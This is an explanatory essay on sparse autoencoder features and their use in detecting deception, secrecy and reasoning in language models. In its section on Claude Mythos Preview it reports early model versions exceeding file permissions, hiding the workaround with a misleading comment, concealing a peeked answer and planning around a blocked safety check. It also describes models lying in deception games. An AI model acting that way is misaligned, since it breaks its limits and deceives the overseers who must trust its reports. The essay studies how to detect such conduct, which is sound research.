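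The expertise direction affects hiring decisions. When Gemma-2-2B judged 111 résumés for an IT job, it recommended hiring 49.6% of the candidates. Adding the direction raised the rate to 74.6%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 24.8%. If a candidate's gender shifted the model's activity along this direction, it could affect who gets hired, even if the model's answers to ordinary questions showed no sign of bias.

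## The feature for secrecy and related features for deception

The secrecy feature (1M/268551) activates on text about things people do in secret or keep hidden. Templeton and colleagues show five examples. Three are film dialogue about "black ops" (covert operations), a comment that someone could have supported a synagogue under a pseudonym, and a passage about losing trust in companies because a secret law or court order can compel them to act. In the other two, a writer reassures someone that they needn't tell anyone what they did, and a film character insists that blood must flow only in the shadows.

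Only one of the examples, a complaint about secret law, contains the word "secret", so the feature isn't just responding to that word. The paper's label for the feature, "Secrecy or discreetness", covers more of the examples than the description in Anthropic's announcement, "conversations about keeping secrets", which doesn't fit the complaint.

### Secrecy, discretion, privacy, concealment and lying

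Secrecy, discretion and lying differ. Suppose Maria has accepted a job with a rival of her current employer.

| Concept | Case | Closest text that activates the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy: deliberately keeping information from others | Maria and the rival agree to tell nobody until she has signed | Covert operations, secret law |
| Discretion: choosing not to mention something | A colleague sees her at the rival's office and doesn't bring it up | Not having to tell anyone what you did |
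| Privacy: information that others have no claim to | Her manager doesn't know what her husband earns | Giving under a pseudonym |
| Concealment: acting to stop others from finding out | She deletes the rival's emails from her work laptop | Blood that flows only in the shadows |
| Lying: saying something you believe is false | Her manager asks if she is leaving, and she says no | None |

The matches in the last column are loose, since giving under a pseudonym could also count as discretion. But none of the five texts contains a lie.

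An assistant ought to be discreet, and discretion isn't dishonesty, which matters to anyone who hopes to catch a dishonest model with this feature. If an assistant refuses to give one customer another customer's address, the feature might well be active, but the assistant hasn't misled anybody. A model can also lie without protecting a secret, for example by flattering the author of a bad poem.

Templeton and colleagues list the secrecy feature alongside several others whose labels sound more sinister. Their examples are mostly about ordinary human affairs, and none of those below involves an AI:

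- **Influence and manipulation (34M/21750411):** tips on staying noticed by your boss, and the saying that the way to a man's heart is through his stomach
- **Treacherous turns (34M/29589962):** companies that add advertising once they dominate a market, and prosecutors who can break their word after a confession
- **Biding time and hiding strength (34M/24580545):** characters waiting for the right moment to take revenge

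### A lie planned on a scratchpad

Templeton and colleagues clamped the secrecy feature to five times its maximum and let Claude reason on a scratchpad, where it writes out its thinking before answering. Claude planned to lie to the user and keep a secret. The team concluded that the feature does seem to induce secretive behaviour.

Neither the feature's label nor any of its five examples includes planning to lie, though. The chat setting may explain the plan to lie, because the user is the only person Claude can keep anything from. If the user asks a direct question, Claude has to refuse, change the subject or lie. A strong push towards secrecy could therefore lead to a lie even if the feature represents only secrecy. Alternatively, the feature may also represent deception, even though its strongest examples don't show it.

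An experiment could separate these explanations by giving Claude a password and telling it that it may openly refuse to discuss the password. Raising a secrecy feature should then make Claude decline to answer, while raising a deception feature should make it deny that there is a password.

### Asking Claude to forget a word

In the scratchpad experiment, steering made Claude dishonest. Templeton and colleagues also tried the reverse, starting from a prompt that reliably produced an untrue answer without steering. They asked Claude to forget a word, and Claude said that it had. A language model can't forget a word that is still in the conversation, because attention gives it access to the word.

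The team found a feature for internal conflict (1M/284095) among those active just before Claude's final answer. It activates most strongly on text about people who feel torn, such as a customer who objects to a company's contract terms but can see the other side. When the team clamped it to twice its maximum before the final answer, Claude revealed the word and explained that it could not forget information. Clamping a feature for openness and honesty (1M/560566) also produced an accurate answer.

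As in the experiments on buggy code, Claude must already have had the information it needed to answer correctly. But it's less clear that the original answer was a lie. When someone says "forget I mentioned it", people understand the reply "already forgotten" as a promise to be discreet rather than a literal claim. Claude may have been following the same convention.

It is also unclear why raising the conflict feature helped. People who describe a dilemma usually set out both sides, so the feature may have led Claude to state the problem openly. Or perhaps any strong disturbance would have interrupted a routine reply. Clamping an unrelated feature, such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, to the same strength would test the second explanation.

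The team says it might not have predicted that the conflict feature would be involved. Someone searching the labels for "deception" or "lying" would have missed it. But the feature is active on all kinds of dilemmas, so it would make a poor lie detector. All of this evidence also comes from a single prompt.

### The Secret Agenda game

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma et al., 2025) tested features on lies that models told without steering. It adapted the party game Secret Hitler, in which a hidden leader wins by getting elected. Each model received a transcript of five rounds and took over as the hidden leader in the sixth, when two other players demanded to know which side it was on. The rules included an explicitly unenforced ban on lying in speeches. The model had a chance of winning if it lied, but would probably lose otherwise.

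All 38 models lied at least once, but not equally often, and the number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30. A model that lies 20% of the time has an 89% chance of lying at least once in ten trials (1 − 0.8¹⁰), but only a 36% chance in two. Grok 3 lied in 2 of its 10 trials, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 lied every time. In a version of the game with teams called Truthers and Liars, Claude 3.7 Sonnet admitted to being a Liar. The researchers lost the records of some trials when a website closed and had too few trials for meaningful confidence intervals.

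DeLeeuw and colleagues prompted the models to play ruthlessly and care only about winning, and they acknowledge that this rules out any claim about spontaneous deception. You could also question whether bluffing in a game that involves bluffing is the kind of deception that worries people.

To see which features were active during the lies, the team took a public dictionary of about 16,000 features for Google's Gemma 2 and searched its automatic labels for words such as "deception" and "dishonesty". Features labelled "deception and betrayal", "falsehoods in political speech", "deception and manipulation" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive in most of the lies. Only one, labelled as secrecy in interactions, was reliably active.

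This is roughly what you would expect if the features respond to text about deception. A liar's speech in this game is full of words like "transparency" and "trust" and doesn't mention lying. The secrecy feature may have been responding to the rules, which describe players as "secretly aligned" and their roles as hidden. But the rules also contain the word "deception", and the features with that label did not activate. The obvious control is to give the model the same transcript but an honest role, and see whether the secrecy feature still activates. DeLeeuw and colleagues leave additional controls to future work.

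The paper's account of the features isn't entirely consistent. An appendix says that the secrecy feature and two of the features described as inactive are "consistently flagged", but it doesn't make clear whether they were flagged by the keyword search or in response to the lies.

### Steering against the lies

The team then tried to stop the lies by steering a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, with a tool from Goodfire. They used a version of the game with snails and slugs to avoid political associations. They chose more than 100 features by hand, including ones labelled as deception, scheming and identity, and turned them down or up as far as the tool allowed. Llama continued to claim that it was a snail, but turning down a feature for bananas stopped the model from mentioning them.

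There were three exceptions:

- Suppressing three features together occasionally prevented the lie, but it made the text much less coherent.
- Maximising a feature for "articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty confessions that read like public apologies.
- Maximising a feature for people falling for trickery made the model lie in response to prompts that otherwise got honest answers.

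The last exception shows that at least one of these features can influence whether the model lies. The second exception suggests that labels can be a poor guide to what a feature does, because nobody looking for an honesty feature would pick one labeled as representing articles and linking words.

The failure to stop the lies by suppressing deception features doesn't show that the dictionary contains no feature, or combination of features, that controls lying. Suppressing a feature that is already inactive changes nothing. The team had found most deception features inactive in Gemma, and if the same was true in Llama, suppressing them could not have worked. The prompt also gave the model a strong reason to lie, which would remain whichever single feature the team suppressed. The result does count against choosing features by their automatic labels.

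DeLeeuw and colleagues report more success when they ignored the labels. They gave a Llama model 149 prompts about insider trading and found that patterns across many features separated cases where it made the trade from those where it refused. But the most useful features included ones for trade execution code, quantity fields and securities regulation, which could separate trading from refusing without indicating anything about honesty.

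### Lying on instruction

Features give a clearer signal when the prompt instructs a model to lie. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge factual statements as true or false. One prompt told the model that it was honest, another told it that it was dishonest and must answer incorrectly, and a neutral prompt did neither. On simple affirmative statements, a small Llama model's accuracy fell from 97% with the neutral prompt to 10% with the dishonest one, so it mostly followed the instruction to answer incorrectly.

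The researchers compared feature activations at the last token before the answer. Activations were similar for the honest and neutral prompts but distinctly different for the dishonest prompt, especially in the early and middle layers. Some individual features changed consistently.

Those features may represent the instruction to lie rather than the lie itself, since the dishonest prompt contains the words "dishonest", "deceptive" and "incorrectly". The honest prompt also adds words about honesty, and these barely changed the activity, so vocabulary alone probably doesn't explain the result. But the models already answered honestly without that prompt, so only the dishonest prompt required them to change their behavior. When a model deceives someone on its own initiative, its prompt contains no such instruction for a feature to respond to.

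### Detecting lies with and without features

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained classifiers on sparse features and on the full ("dense") activity of Gemma 2 27B. They found that the two performed similarly, although they had expected features to isolate the signal of deception more cleanly. The earlier comparisons on other tasks also found no general advantage for features over ordinary probes.

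The type of lie mattered much more. Moustafa and colleagues tested their classifiers on four kinds of lie that differed from the training examples. In one test, which is especially close to secrecy, a model had been taught the user's gender and told to keep it secret during further training. An answer counted as a lie if the model denied knowing the user's gender.

The table gives results for the dense activations of another model, Mistral Small 3.1, about two thirds of the way through its layers. A score of 1 means the classifier ranks every lie above every honest answer, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

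| Type of lie | Trained on other lies | Trained on the same test |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming a false identity, such as being human | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Choosing wrong answers in a harmful context | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.13 | 0.95 |

A score of 0.13 is far worse than guessing. The classifier nearly always rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies. In the test about gender, it caught only 10% of the lies at the usual threshold.

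The last column shows that the activity did contain information that separated lies from honest answers. The classifiers in that column trained on half of each test and predicted the other half. They also used activity from a follow-up question asking whether the previous answer was deceptive, but that doesn't explain their success, because a classifier that used the same question and trained on other lies never scored above 0.55.

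There may be no single signal for lying. Denying that you know someone's gender and pretending to be human might have little in common inside a model. If so, a larger dictionary might give a separate feature for each kind of lie, but it couldn't give one that detects them all. Alternatively, classifiers trained on the same test may have learned accidental differences between its honest and dishonest answers that don't carry over to other tests.

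### Concealment in Claude Mythos Preview

The strongest evidence that features can track real misconduct comes from Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026. Early versions, which Anthropic used internally, occasionally broke rules to finish a task and then hid what they had done. Automated monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million sessions with Anthropic's coding tool, and found none by the final version. In a separate risk report, Anthropic says it doesn't believe the model has dangerous coherent goals.

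The card's section on "white-box" analyses, which examine a model's internal activity, describes how Anthropic searched for trouble during training:

1. An automated system wrote pairs of texts with and without a given concept and used them to choose features. The concepts included deception, unsafe behaviour, distress, cheating on the training reward and awareness of being tested. Researchers added features they had noticed while reading individual transcripts.
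2. They regularly sampled training transcripts and recorded each feature's highest activation.
3. They flagged a transcript if this was in the top 1% by the standard of a reference set.
4. Claude grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it.
5. After further filtering, people reviewed the most worrying groups.

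Step 4 is necessary because these features, like Sonnet's, also activate on text about a concept, so Claude had to use the transcripts to tell whether the model was deceiving someone or reading about deception. The threshold in step 3 is relative, so it would flag some transcripts even if the model never misbehaved. Anthropic's examples show that the method can find real problems, but they don't show how many it misses.

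A "deception" feature chosen from pairs of texts might respond to wording that often accompanies deception, rather than to deception itself. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with features chosen by contrast as signs of reasoning. A language model could write texts that activated these features but contained no reasoning, and could paraphrase real reasoning so that the features no longer activated. Anthropic again used the general procedure of choosing features from pairs of texts for a later model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the risk isn't specific to one release.

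In the first of two cover-ups that Anthropic examined closely, the model found a way to edit files it had no permission to edit. It designed the workaround to remove itself afterwards and added a comment giving a harmless reason. Features for strategic manipulation and for concealed or deceptive actions were active as it did so.

In the second, the model accidentally saw an answer it had been told not to look up. It submitted the answer without disclosing this and widened its stated margin of error so that the result would look less suspicious. Features for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation were active at that point.

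### Did the model know that it was deceiving?

Anthropic infers from such activity that the early versions were "aware their actions were deceptive", even where their written reasoning left this unclear. The timing of the activity in the second cover-up gives this inference some support. No worrying features were active when the model wrote the search that accidentally revealed the answer. Features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active only after the answer appeared. If they had been responding just to the general subject of the session, they should have been active earlier.

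But in that case the model had also written that its margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight", so anyone reading its reasoning could see the problem without a sparse autoencoder. The first cover-up is a better test because the model's comment gave an innocent explanation and the features pointed to a different one.

A second method produced a result consistent with the features. Anthropic had trained an earlier version of the model to describe internal activity in words, and it described the first cover-up as a "cleanup to avoid detection". Anthropic warns that this method can invent details but treats recurring concepts as solid evidence. The two results are not fully independent, since both methods read the same activity. If that activity contains a description of how the session would look to an outsider, both methods could pick it up, whether or not the model was treating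 its own conduct as deceptive.

A third episode in the same card shows why representing concealment is different from knowingly deceiving. An automated safety check blocked something the model was trying to do, and the model planned a way around the block. Several secrecy features were active, although the text it was writing didn't mention secrecy. The verbal descriptions, however, suggested that the model regarded its plan as legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the features tracked that the model was getting around a check, not a belief that this was wrong.

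A feature for guilt can also be active when the model has done little wrong. In one training task, the model had to delete some files, but a bug left it without a tool for deleting them. It emptied them instead, which was a valid solution. While it considered emptying them, a feature for guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing was active. The model may have represented the missing tool as an implied prohibition, as Anthropic suggests, or the label may overstate what the feature responds to.

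Anthropic's case studies are also an easier test than the Secret Agenda game. DeLeeuw and colleagues chose features by their labels and then checked whether they were active during lies. In the two cover-ups, Anthropic already knew about the misconduct and looked through the active features for an explanation. There are so many features that a few with suitable labels might be active in almost any session about permissions and security. Interpreting their activity requires knowing how often the same features are equally active in similar sessions where the model behaves well. The training monitor compares transcripts with a reference set, but the case studies don't include this matched comparison.

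Steering could show whether such features influence misconduct, but Anthropic's results are hard to interpret. Its most detailed experiment used a feature for "unsafe and risky code" in a session where the model was searching for login credentials it hadn't received. Turning the feature down made the model do the task by ordinary means. Turning it up also reduced the searching, because the model often called the task unsafe and refused to continue. In some other sessions, a moderate increase led to more misconduct and only a larger one led to refusal.

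Anthropic's explanation is that the feature represents both the forbidden action and its bad reputation, so activating it slightly brings the idea to mind, while activating it strongly triggers a refusal. When researchers clamped a similarly labeled feature to a high value in Claude 3 Sonnet, the model instead wrote insecure code. As with the gender bias feature, you can't predict from the label which way steering will push the model. The same may be true of features for concealment, and suppressing one to make a model honest could instead remove some of its hesitation to conceal things.

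## Whether a feature matches its label

A label can fail in two ways. The feature may be active on text that has nothing to do with the labelled concept, or it may stay inactive on text that does. Specificity measures how well a feature avoids the first problem, and sensitivity how well it avoids the second:

specificity = P(concept is present, given that the feature is active)

sensitivity = P(feature is active, given that the concept is present)

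Most machine learning researchers call these precision and recall. Doctors use "specificity" to mean the share of healthy people who test negative, and the difference from precision matters a lot when the concept is rare.

### How Anthropic scored specificity

Templeton and colleagues scored four features of Claude 3 Sonnet, labeled as the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. They took about 1,000 activations of each feature from the autoencoder's training data, highlighted the active tokens, and had Claude 3 Opus judge how well the label described the text.

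| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The feature is irrelevant to the whole text |
| 1 | It is only vaguely related, or not related to anything near the highlighted tokens |
| 2 | It is loosely related to the highlighted tokens, or related to the text near them |
| 3 | It cleanly identifies the highlighted text |

The strong activations fitted the labels very well, but the weak ones often didn't. The Golden Gate Bridge feature's strongest activations were almost all on references to the bridge, while its weaker ones also occurred on other bridges, monuments and San Francisco landmarks.

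Templeton and colleagues offer several explanations. The strength of an activation might represent how confident the model is that the concept is present, or how central an example is to the concept. The autoencoder might have separated the features badly, or directions that aren't quite at right angles might interfere with each other. Or the label might be slightly wrong in a way that shows only in the weaker activations. The label could stay the same under the first two explanations but would need rewriting under the last. We can't determine from the scores which explanation is right.

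The team picked these four features because their labels are easy to check. It found that randomly chosen features scored significantly higher on the rubric than randomly chosen neurons. But it published no rubric scores for the code error, gender bias and secrecy features, and it says abstract features are harder to assess this way.

### What the bridge feature is usually active on

Most activations are weak, so a feature can fit its label in its top examples and still be active mostly on other things. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique written soon after the study came out, makes this point about the bridge feature. By Anthropic's own scores, the feature's median activation is irrelevant to the bridge. Judging by eye from Anthropic's graph, the critic estimates that less than 10% of the activations are strong enough to fit the label, and considers it misleading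 to name the feature after them.

This is easy to miss in Anthropic's evenly spaced bands of example texts, because a band with very few activations takes up as much space as one with nearly all of them. The critic suggests printing each band's share of the activations next to it.

One reader replied that the size of an activation matters. Removing weak activations does less damage to a model's predictions than removing strong ones, so it makes sense to weight each activation by its strength. Suppose a feature has 100 activations, of which 90 have strength 1 and are irrelevant, while 10 have strength 20 and fit the label. Counting them equally gives a specificity of 10%. Weighting them gives

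(10 × 20) / (10 × 20 + 90 × 1) = 200 / 290 ≈ 69%

Templeton and colleagues similarly argue that the largest activations affect the model's behavior most, and that rounding weak ones down to zero can improve specificity without making the reconstruction much worse. The critic was open to something like this and suggested treating a feature as active only above about half its maximum activation.

I think both sides have a point here, because they have different uses in mind.

 

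The label fails at weak activations, far below the level reached by clamping the bridge feature to ten times its maximum. But someone who wants to use a feature as an alarm has to deal with weak activations too. The same reader pointed out that ignoring weak activations everywhere is also risky, because a model might represent a code error or a deception through weak activations of several features at once.

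### A code error alarm

The critic gives the example of an alarm that shuts an AI down if its code error feature is active too often. This use wouldn't work, as some invented numbers illustrate.

Suppose 100 tokens in a million contain a code error, and the feature is active on 90 of them and on 1,000 other tokens. Raising the threshold so that only stronger activations count leaves 60 tokens with errors and 10 without.

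| | Any activation | Strong activations only |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 90 | 60 |
| Errors missed | 10 | 40 |
| False alarms | 1,000 | 10 |
| Specificity | 8% | 86% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 60% |

At the lower threshold, only 90 of 1,090 alarms are correct, even though the feature is wrongly active on just 0.1% of the error-free tokens (a specificity of 99.9%). Most of the alarms are false because errors are so rare. If errors were ten times as common, about 47% of the alarms would be correct, and on a test set in which half the tokens contained errors, 99.9% would be. A feature can therefore do very well on a handful of buggy and correct programs but still produce mostly false alarms where errors are rare.

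The better threshold depends on what happens after an alarm. A programmer who can check each one quickly might accept 12 alarms for every real error. If each alarm triggers an automatic shutdown, the higher threshold is probably better, even though it misses 40 errors.

Autoencoder design involves a similar trade-off. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) tests autoencoders on synthetic data, where the true features are known. Letting more features be active at once raised sensitivity but lowered specificity. The best design scored about 0.88 on F1, which combines the two measures. Linear classifiers trained on the same data, with the correct answers supplied, averaged 0.974.

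### Why sensitivity is harder to measure

You can measure a feature's specificity just by reading the texts on which it is active. Measuring its sensitivity requires a fair sample of texts that contain the concept, whether or not the feature responds to them. Templeton and colleagues had no unbiased way to collect such a sample. They also suspected that many features represent something narrower than their labels, and expected the problem to get worse as features become more abstract. Their only check of sensitivity was the bridge feature's response to a Wikipedia sentence in several languages.

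Two months later, Turner, Jermyn and Batson reported a larger test in *Measuring Feature Sensitivity Using Dataset Filtering*, a note on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 snippets of text from 0 to 10 for relevance to each of the same four features' labels. They then checked whether each feature was active anywhere in the snippets that scored 9 or 10 for its label. The Golden Gate Bridge came up too rarely to test its feature.

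The other three features were inactive in most of the relevant snippets. The brain sciences feature didn't respond to a passage Claude had rated 10, about nerve fibres failing to grow through scar tissue. The tourist attractions feature didn't respond to a passage on Angkor Wat. Each of the three was still among the most sensitive 10% of features for its concept, but other features were much more sensitive. One for the history of tourist attractions (1M/11480) was active in every snippet that scored at least 9.

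Turner and colleagues found that several features often share a concept. For example, when the brain sciences feature was inactive, a feature that responds near the word "brain" was often active. But they couldn't explain every clear instance of a concept this way, and they warn that in the worst case the dictionary is missing part of the information stored in Sonnet.

The brain sciences label may also be too broad. Most of the examples that Templeton and colleagues show for this feature are casual conversations about neuroscience books and what to study, whereas the passage on nerve fibres reads like a research abstract. A narrower label, such as "casual discussion of brain science", would be consistent with the feature not activating on that passage.

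Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoided this ambiguity by leaving labels out. They tested Gemma 2 2B as follows:

1. Collect 15 short texts that activate a feature.
2. Show them to GPT-4.1-mini, without a label, and ask for ten new texts of the same kind.
3. Count how many of the ten activate the feature.

Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries of about 65,000 features, and 0.85 to 0.87 in dictionaries of a million. Some features had low sensitivity despite having good labels. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth.

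Flaws in the new texts don't seem to explain why some failed to activate a feature. In a blind comparison, people rated 79% of those texts as indistinguishable from the feature's examples, compared with 83% of real activating texts.

These averages probably make the features look better than they are, though. Tian and colleagues left out any feature that had fewer than 15 examples in two million tokens, or that often stopped activating when they cut its examples to about 20 tokens. This removed 79% of the features in the million-feature dictionary. A secrecy feature that activates on a cover-up only when given a whole paragraph of context would be removed.

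Turner and colleagues found that features mostly did not activate, while Tian and colleagues found sensitivity near 0.9, but they were testing different things. A feature can respond reliably to texts like its examples and still miss most of what its label covers. Early trials by Tian and colleagues suggested this. Adding automated labels to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, which they attributed to labels that were too general. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature labeled "third-person singular verbs" that actually responds to the word "Hates" in film titles.

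Other content in the text may also keep a feature from activating. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reports that, in synthetic data, some features that were active when a concept appeared alone became inactive when two concepts appeared together, while hardly any unexpected features became active. The loss of active features was moderate, and weaker in the more realistic settings with more concepts. If it also occurs in language models, short test cases such as "1 / 0" would overstate how well a feature detects errors in a long program.

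### Features for reasoning that respond to words

The most demanding test of an abstract label so far comes from Ma and colleagues, who looked for features that represent reasoning. They required a genuine reasoning feature to meet three criteria:

- **Specificity:** it is reliably active on text that involves reasoning, and much less active on other text.
- **No spurious correlation:** it stays inactive on text that only contains phrases typical of reasoning, such as "therefore" or "let us consider".
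- **Invariance:** it stays active when someone rewords the reasoning without changing its logic.

They worked with 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, using six open models. The reasoning texts were worked solutions to hard maths problems and reasoned answers to general questions, and the comparison texts came from a large collection of ordinary writing. For each combination, they picked the 100 features that best separated the two, using Cohen's d:

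d = (mean activation on reasoning − mean activation on other text) / standard deviation

By convention, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. In the main experiments, the chosen features averaged between 0.68 and 1.04, so they separated the texts fairly well. Many studies stop at this point and call such features "reasoning features".

Ma and colleagues found the words and short phrases that activated each feature most, and inserted a few of them into text that contained no reasoning. They tried putting three words at the start, scattering them through the text, replacing existing words with them, and adding longer phrases. This raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the combination.

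That range includes small effects, and the team classified each feature by whichever insertion method worked best, which makes an effect easier to find. For large effects alone, the range in the main experiments is 23% to 66%, so a few words still account for much of the activation in many features.

**Writing counterexamples.** In the main experiments, 248 of the features that had resisted the inserted words went on to a harder test. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, used what activated each feature to form a hypothesis about the pattern the feature responded to. It then wrote texts that contained the suspected pattern but no reasoning, and texts that kept the reasoning but changed the wording. A text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it produced more than half of the feature's highest activation on real reasoning. A reworded text counted if it produced less than 5% of that highest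 activation. The model had up to ten rounds to produce three counterexamples of each kind.

None of the 248 features passed. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down", and others to the formal style of "We are given" or "The problem asks". Gemini judged with high confidence that 236 of them were responding to something other than reasoning.

Steering didn't support the interpretation that these features represent reasoning either. When Ma and colleagues amplified the three top features in one model, its scores on two sets of hard questions fell or stayed the same. They give this result little weight, since a feature for the word "wait" could change how a model writes, and even its answers, without representing any reasoning.

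The test is very strict, since a determined opponent with ten attempts could probably fool most detectors, including useful ones. The counterexamples don't show how often a feature goes wrong on ordinary text, and the language model that wrote them also made the final judgement. The result concerns only single features, so a model might still represent reasoning across many features, or through ones that respond to both the words and the reasoning. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this last limit.

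### Why sparsity can favour a fixed phrase

Ma and colleagues also explain why an autoencoder might learn the phrase and lose the behaviour. They model the activity on a piece of reasoning as

**h** = a**v**₁ + b**g**

Here **v**₁ is the direction of a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", and a is the cue's strength. The vector **g** represents everything else about the reasoning, which varies from text to text and is spread randomly over k − 1 other directions, with overall strength b.

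Even if the dictionary contains all of these directions, the sparsity penalty shrinks each activation by λ/2, as in the two-dimensional example, and sets any activation smaller than λ/2 to zero.

Now let λ be 1, and suppose the cue and the rest of the reasoning each have strength 1. The cue lies along one direction, so its activation falls from 1 to 0.5. If the rest is spread over 100 directions, its typical size along each is 0.1, because 100 × 0.1² = 1. Values of this size are far below 0.5, so nearly all of them become zero. By Ma and colleagues' formula, less than a millionth of the rest's squared strength remains on average, compared with a quarter of the cue's.

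This happens even though the dictionary is perfect and the two parts are equally strong. The penalty is lower for representing something that is always the same than for representing something that takes a different form each time.

However, the conclusion assumes that different pieces of reasoning have no direction in common apart from the cue. If they did share one, it would survive the penalty just as the cue does. The argument therefore explains what an autoencoder would do if reasoning had no direction of its own, but it can't establish whether reasoning, or secrecy, actually lacks one.

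### Which tests the three features have faced

Anthropic found Sonnet's three features by using individual prompts and then reading the examples, while Ma and colleagues found their candidates by ranking features by how well each one separated two large collections of text. But a feature found from one or two prompts could also be responding to a phrase rather than the concept in its label, and only the code error feature has been tested much for this.

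| Test | Code error | Gender bias | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active on varied examples | Yes | Yes, among its top examples | Yes, among its top examples |
| Inactive on similar text without the concept | Yes, for English typos | No result | No result |
| Active when the form changes | Yes, in three programming languages | No result | No result |
| Inserted words | No result | No result | No result |
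| Model-written counterexamples | No result | No result | No result |
| Effect of steering fits the label | Mostly | Partly | Partly |

All three features would be easy to test on text that contains related words but not the concept itself. For code errors, you could put names like "crash" and "unsafe" into a program that works, since most of the feature's published examples contain a hint of this kind. For gender bias, you could use "The women's ward has hired two nurses", which mentions women and a profession but doesn't comment on who does the job. For secrecy, you could use "The secret of good bread is time", in which nobody is keeping a secret.

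Testing a feature on reworded examples matters most for secrecy, because people can keep a secret in many ways. A secrecy feature should respond to "Only two of us knew, and we meant it to stay that way", even though the sentence doesn't contain the word "secret". Code errors are easier to judge, because people don't have to argue about whether a counterexample is fair. The code error feature responds to both a misspelled variable and a division by zero, which suggests that these errors share a direction in Sonnet. Gender bias is harder to judge, because people would first have to agree on whether a remark about the share of women in nursing counts as bias.

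Even a feature that passed all of these tests might not affect the output as its label suggests. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) estimates each feature's effect from the model's weights by calculating which output tokens its direction promotes. In two Gemma 2 models, only about a quarter of the features promoted a coherent group of tokens.

Liu and Deng then ablated some of these features on the prompts that activated them most. In 88% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and layer, this changed the score of the feature's top token more than ablating a comparable feature without a coherent group did.

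### Features from models that have learned nothing

Features from an untrained model can also get good interpretability scores, so a good score is weaker evidence than it looks. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia language models with random numbers. They trained autoencoders on the activity of the original and randomized models, then scored automated labels for 100 features from each autoencoder.

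In many settings, the random models' features scored about as well as the trained models'. The gap narrowed as model size increased. As a control, the team gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, and the scores fell nearly to chance.

Labels for a random model's features may score highly because the model still turns a word such as "bridge" into much the same numbers each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature for it. The label "the word bridge" would then be correct and its high score justified, even though it wouldn't describe anything the model had learned.

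Heap and colleagues found a difference between trained and random models when they measured how many different tokens activated each feature. Features in trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, while those in random models responded to only about one or a few tokens in every layer. The usual scores therefore don't measure how abstract a feature is, the property that matters most for features like the three in Sonnet. Heap and colleagues call their measure preliminary, and they don't claim that autoencoders learn nothing interesting from trained models.

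Other tests better distinguish real models from random ones. *SAEBench* (2025) reports that autoencoders trained on a real model did significantly better than those trained on a random one on most measures that use known concepts, especially when only a few features could be used to identify a concept. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also found high scores for features from a random version of GPT-2, but those features didn't reappear when the autoencoder was trained again from a different starting point.

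Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay close to its random starting direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. These features scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for a normal autoencoder, and did about as well at identifying concepts and editing facts. Some had abstract labels, such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals".

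However, a similarity of 0.8 leaves more room for learning than it may seem. A direction of length 1 can keep 0.8 of its random starting direction and still have a learned part of length 0.6. That is large compared with the similarity between two random directions in this model, Gemma 2 2B, which is typically only about 0.02. When the team instead randomly chose what each feature reads from the model and kept it fixed, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not as a judgment on sparse autoencoders.

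Anthropic's case for the code error feature doesn't depend on this kind of score. Its English test used the same typo as the code, "rihgt", so a feature for that one string of letters, like those from a random model, would have been active in both. The gender bias and secrecy features haven't been tested with a control like this. Their top examples vary in wording, so the features are unlikely to be responding to a single word, but they could still be responding to a broader pattern of phrasing.

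## How the features depend on the autoencoder

A feature can have an accurate label and still exist only because of how researchers set up the autoencoder. When researchers train a second autoencoder on the same layer but change its size or its random starting values, it finds only some of the same features. If features are units of the model, the second autoencoder should find all of them again.

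### Splitting

A larger dictionary can have several specific features where a smaller one has a single general feature, which is called feature splitting. Templeton and colleagues found one feature for San Francisco in the 1M dictionary of Claude 3 Sonnet, two in the same region of the 4M dictionary, and eleven in the 34M dictionary. Bricken and colleagues had already seen feature splitting in their one-layer model, where a feature for base64 (a way of writing any data as plain characters) split into three, for letters, digits and encoded text.

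Larger dictionaries also contain features for things that smaller ones miss. For example, the 4M and 34M dictionaries have a group of earthquake features near the San Francisco ones, but in the 1M dictionary, none of the features nearest to San Francisco is about earthquakes.

Splitting does little harm if the new features together cover everything the old one did, because a researcher can add them up. But it makes the number of features Sonnet has for San Francisco depend on the dictionary. The same goes for bugs. The code error feature comes from the smallest dictionary, and the largest may well split it into many features.

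### Absorption

Sometimes the old feature stops firing on cases that the new features cover. Suppose a model has one direction for "this code contains an error" and another, at right angles to it, for "division by zero". A misspelled variable gives (1, 0), while division by zero gives (1, 1) because it is also an error.

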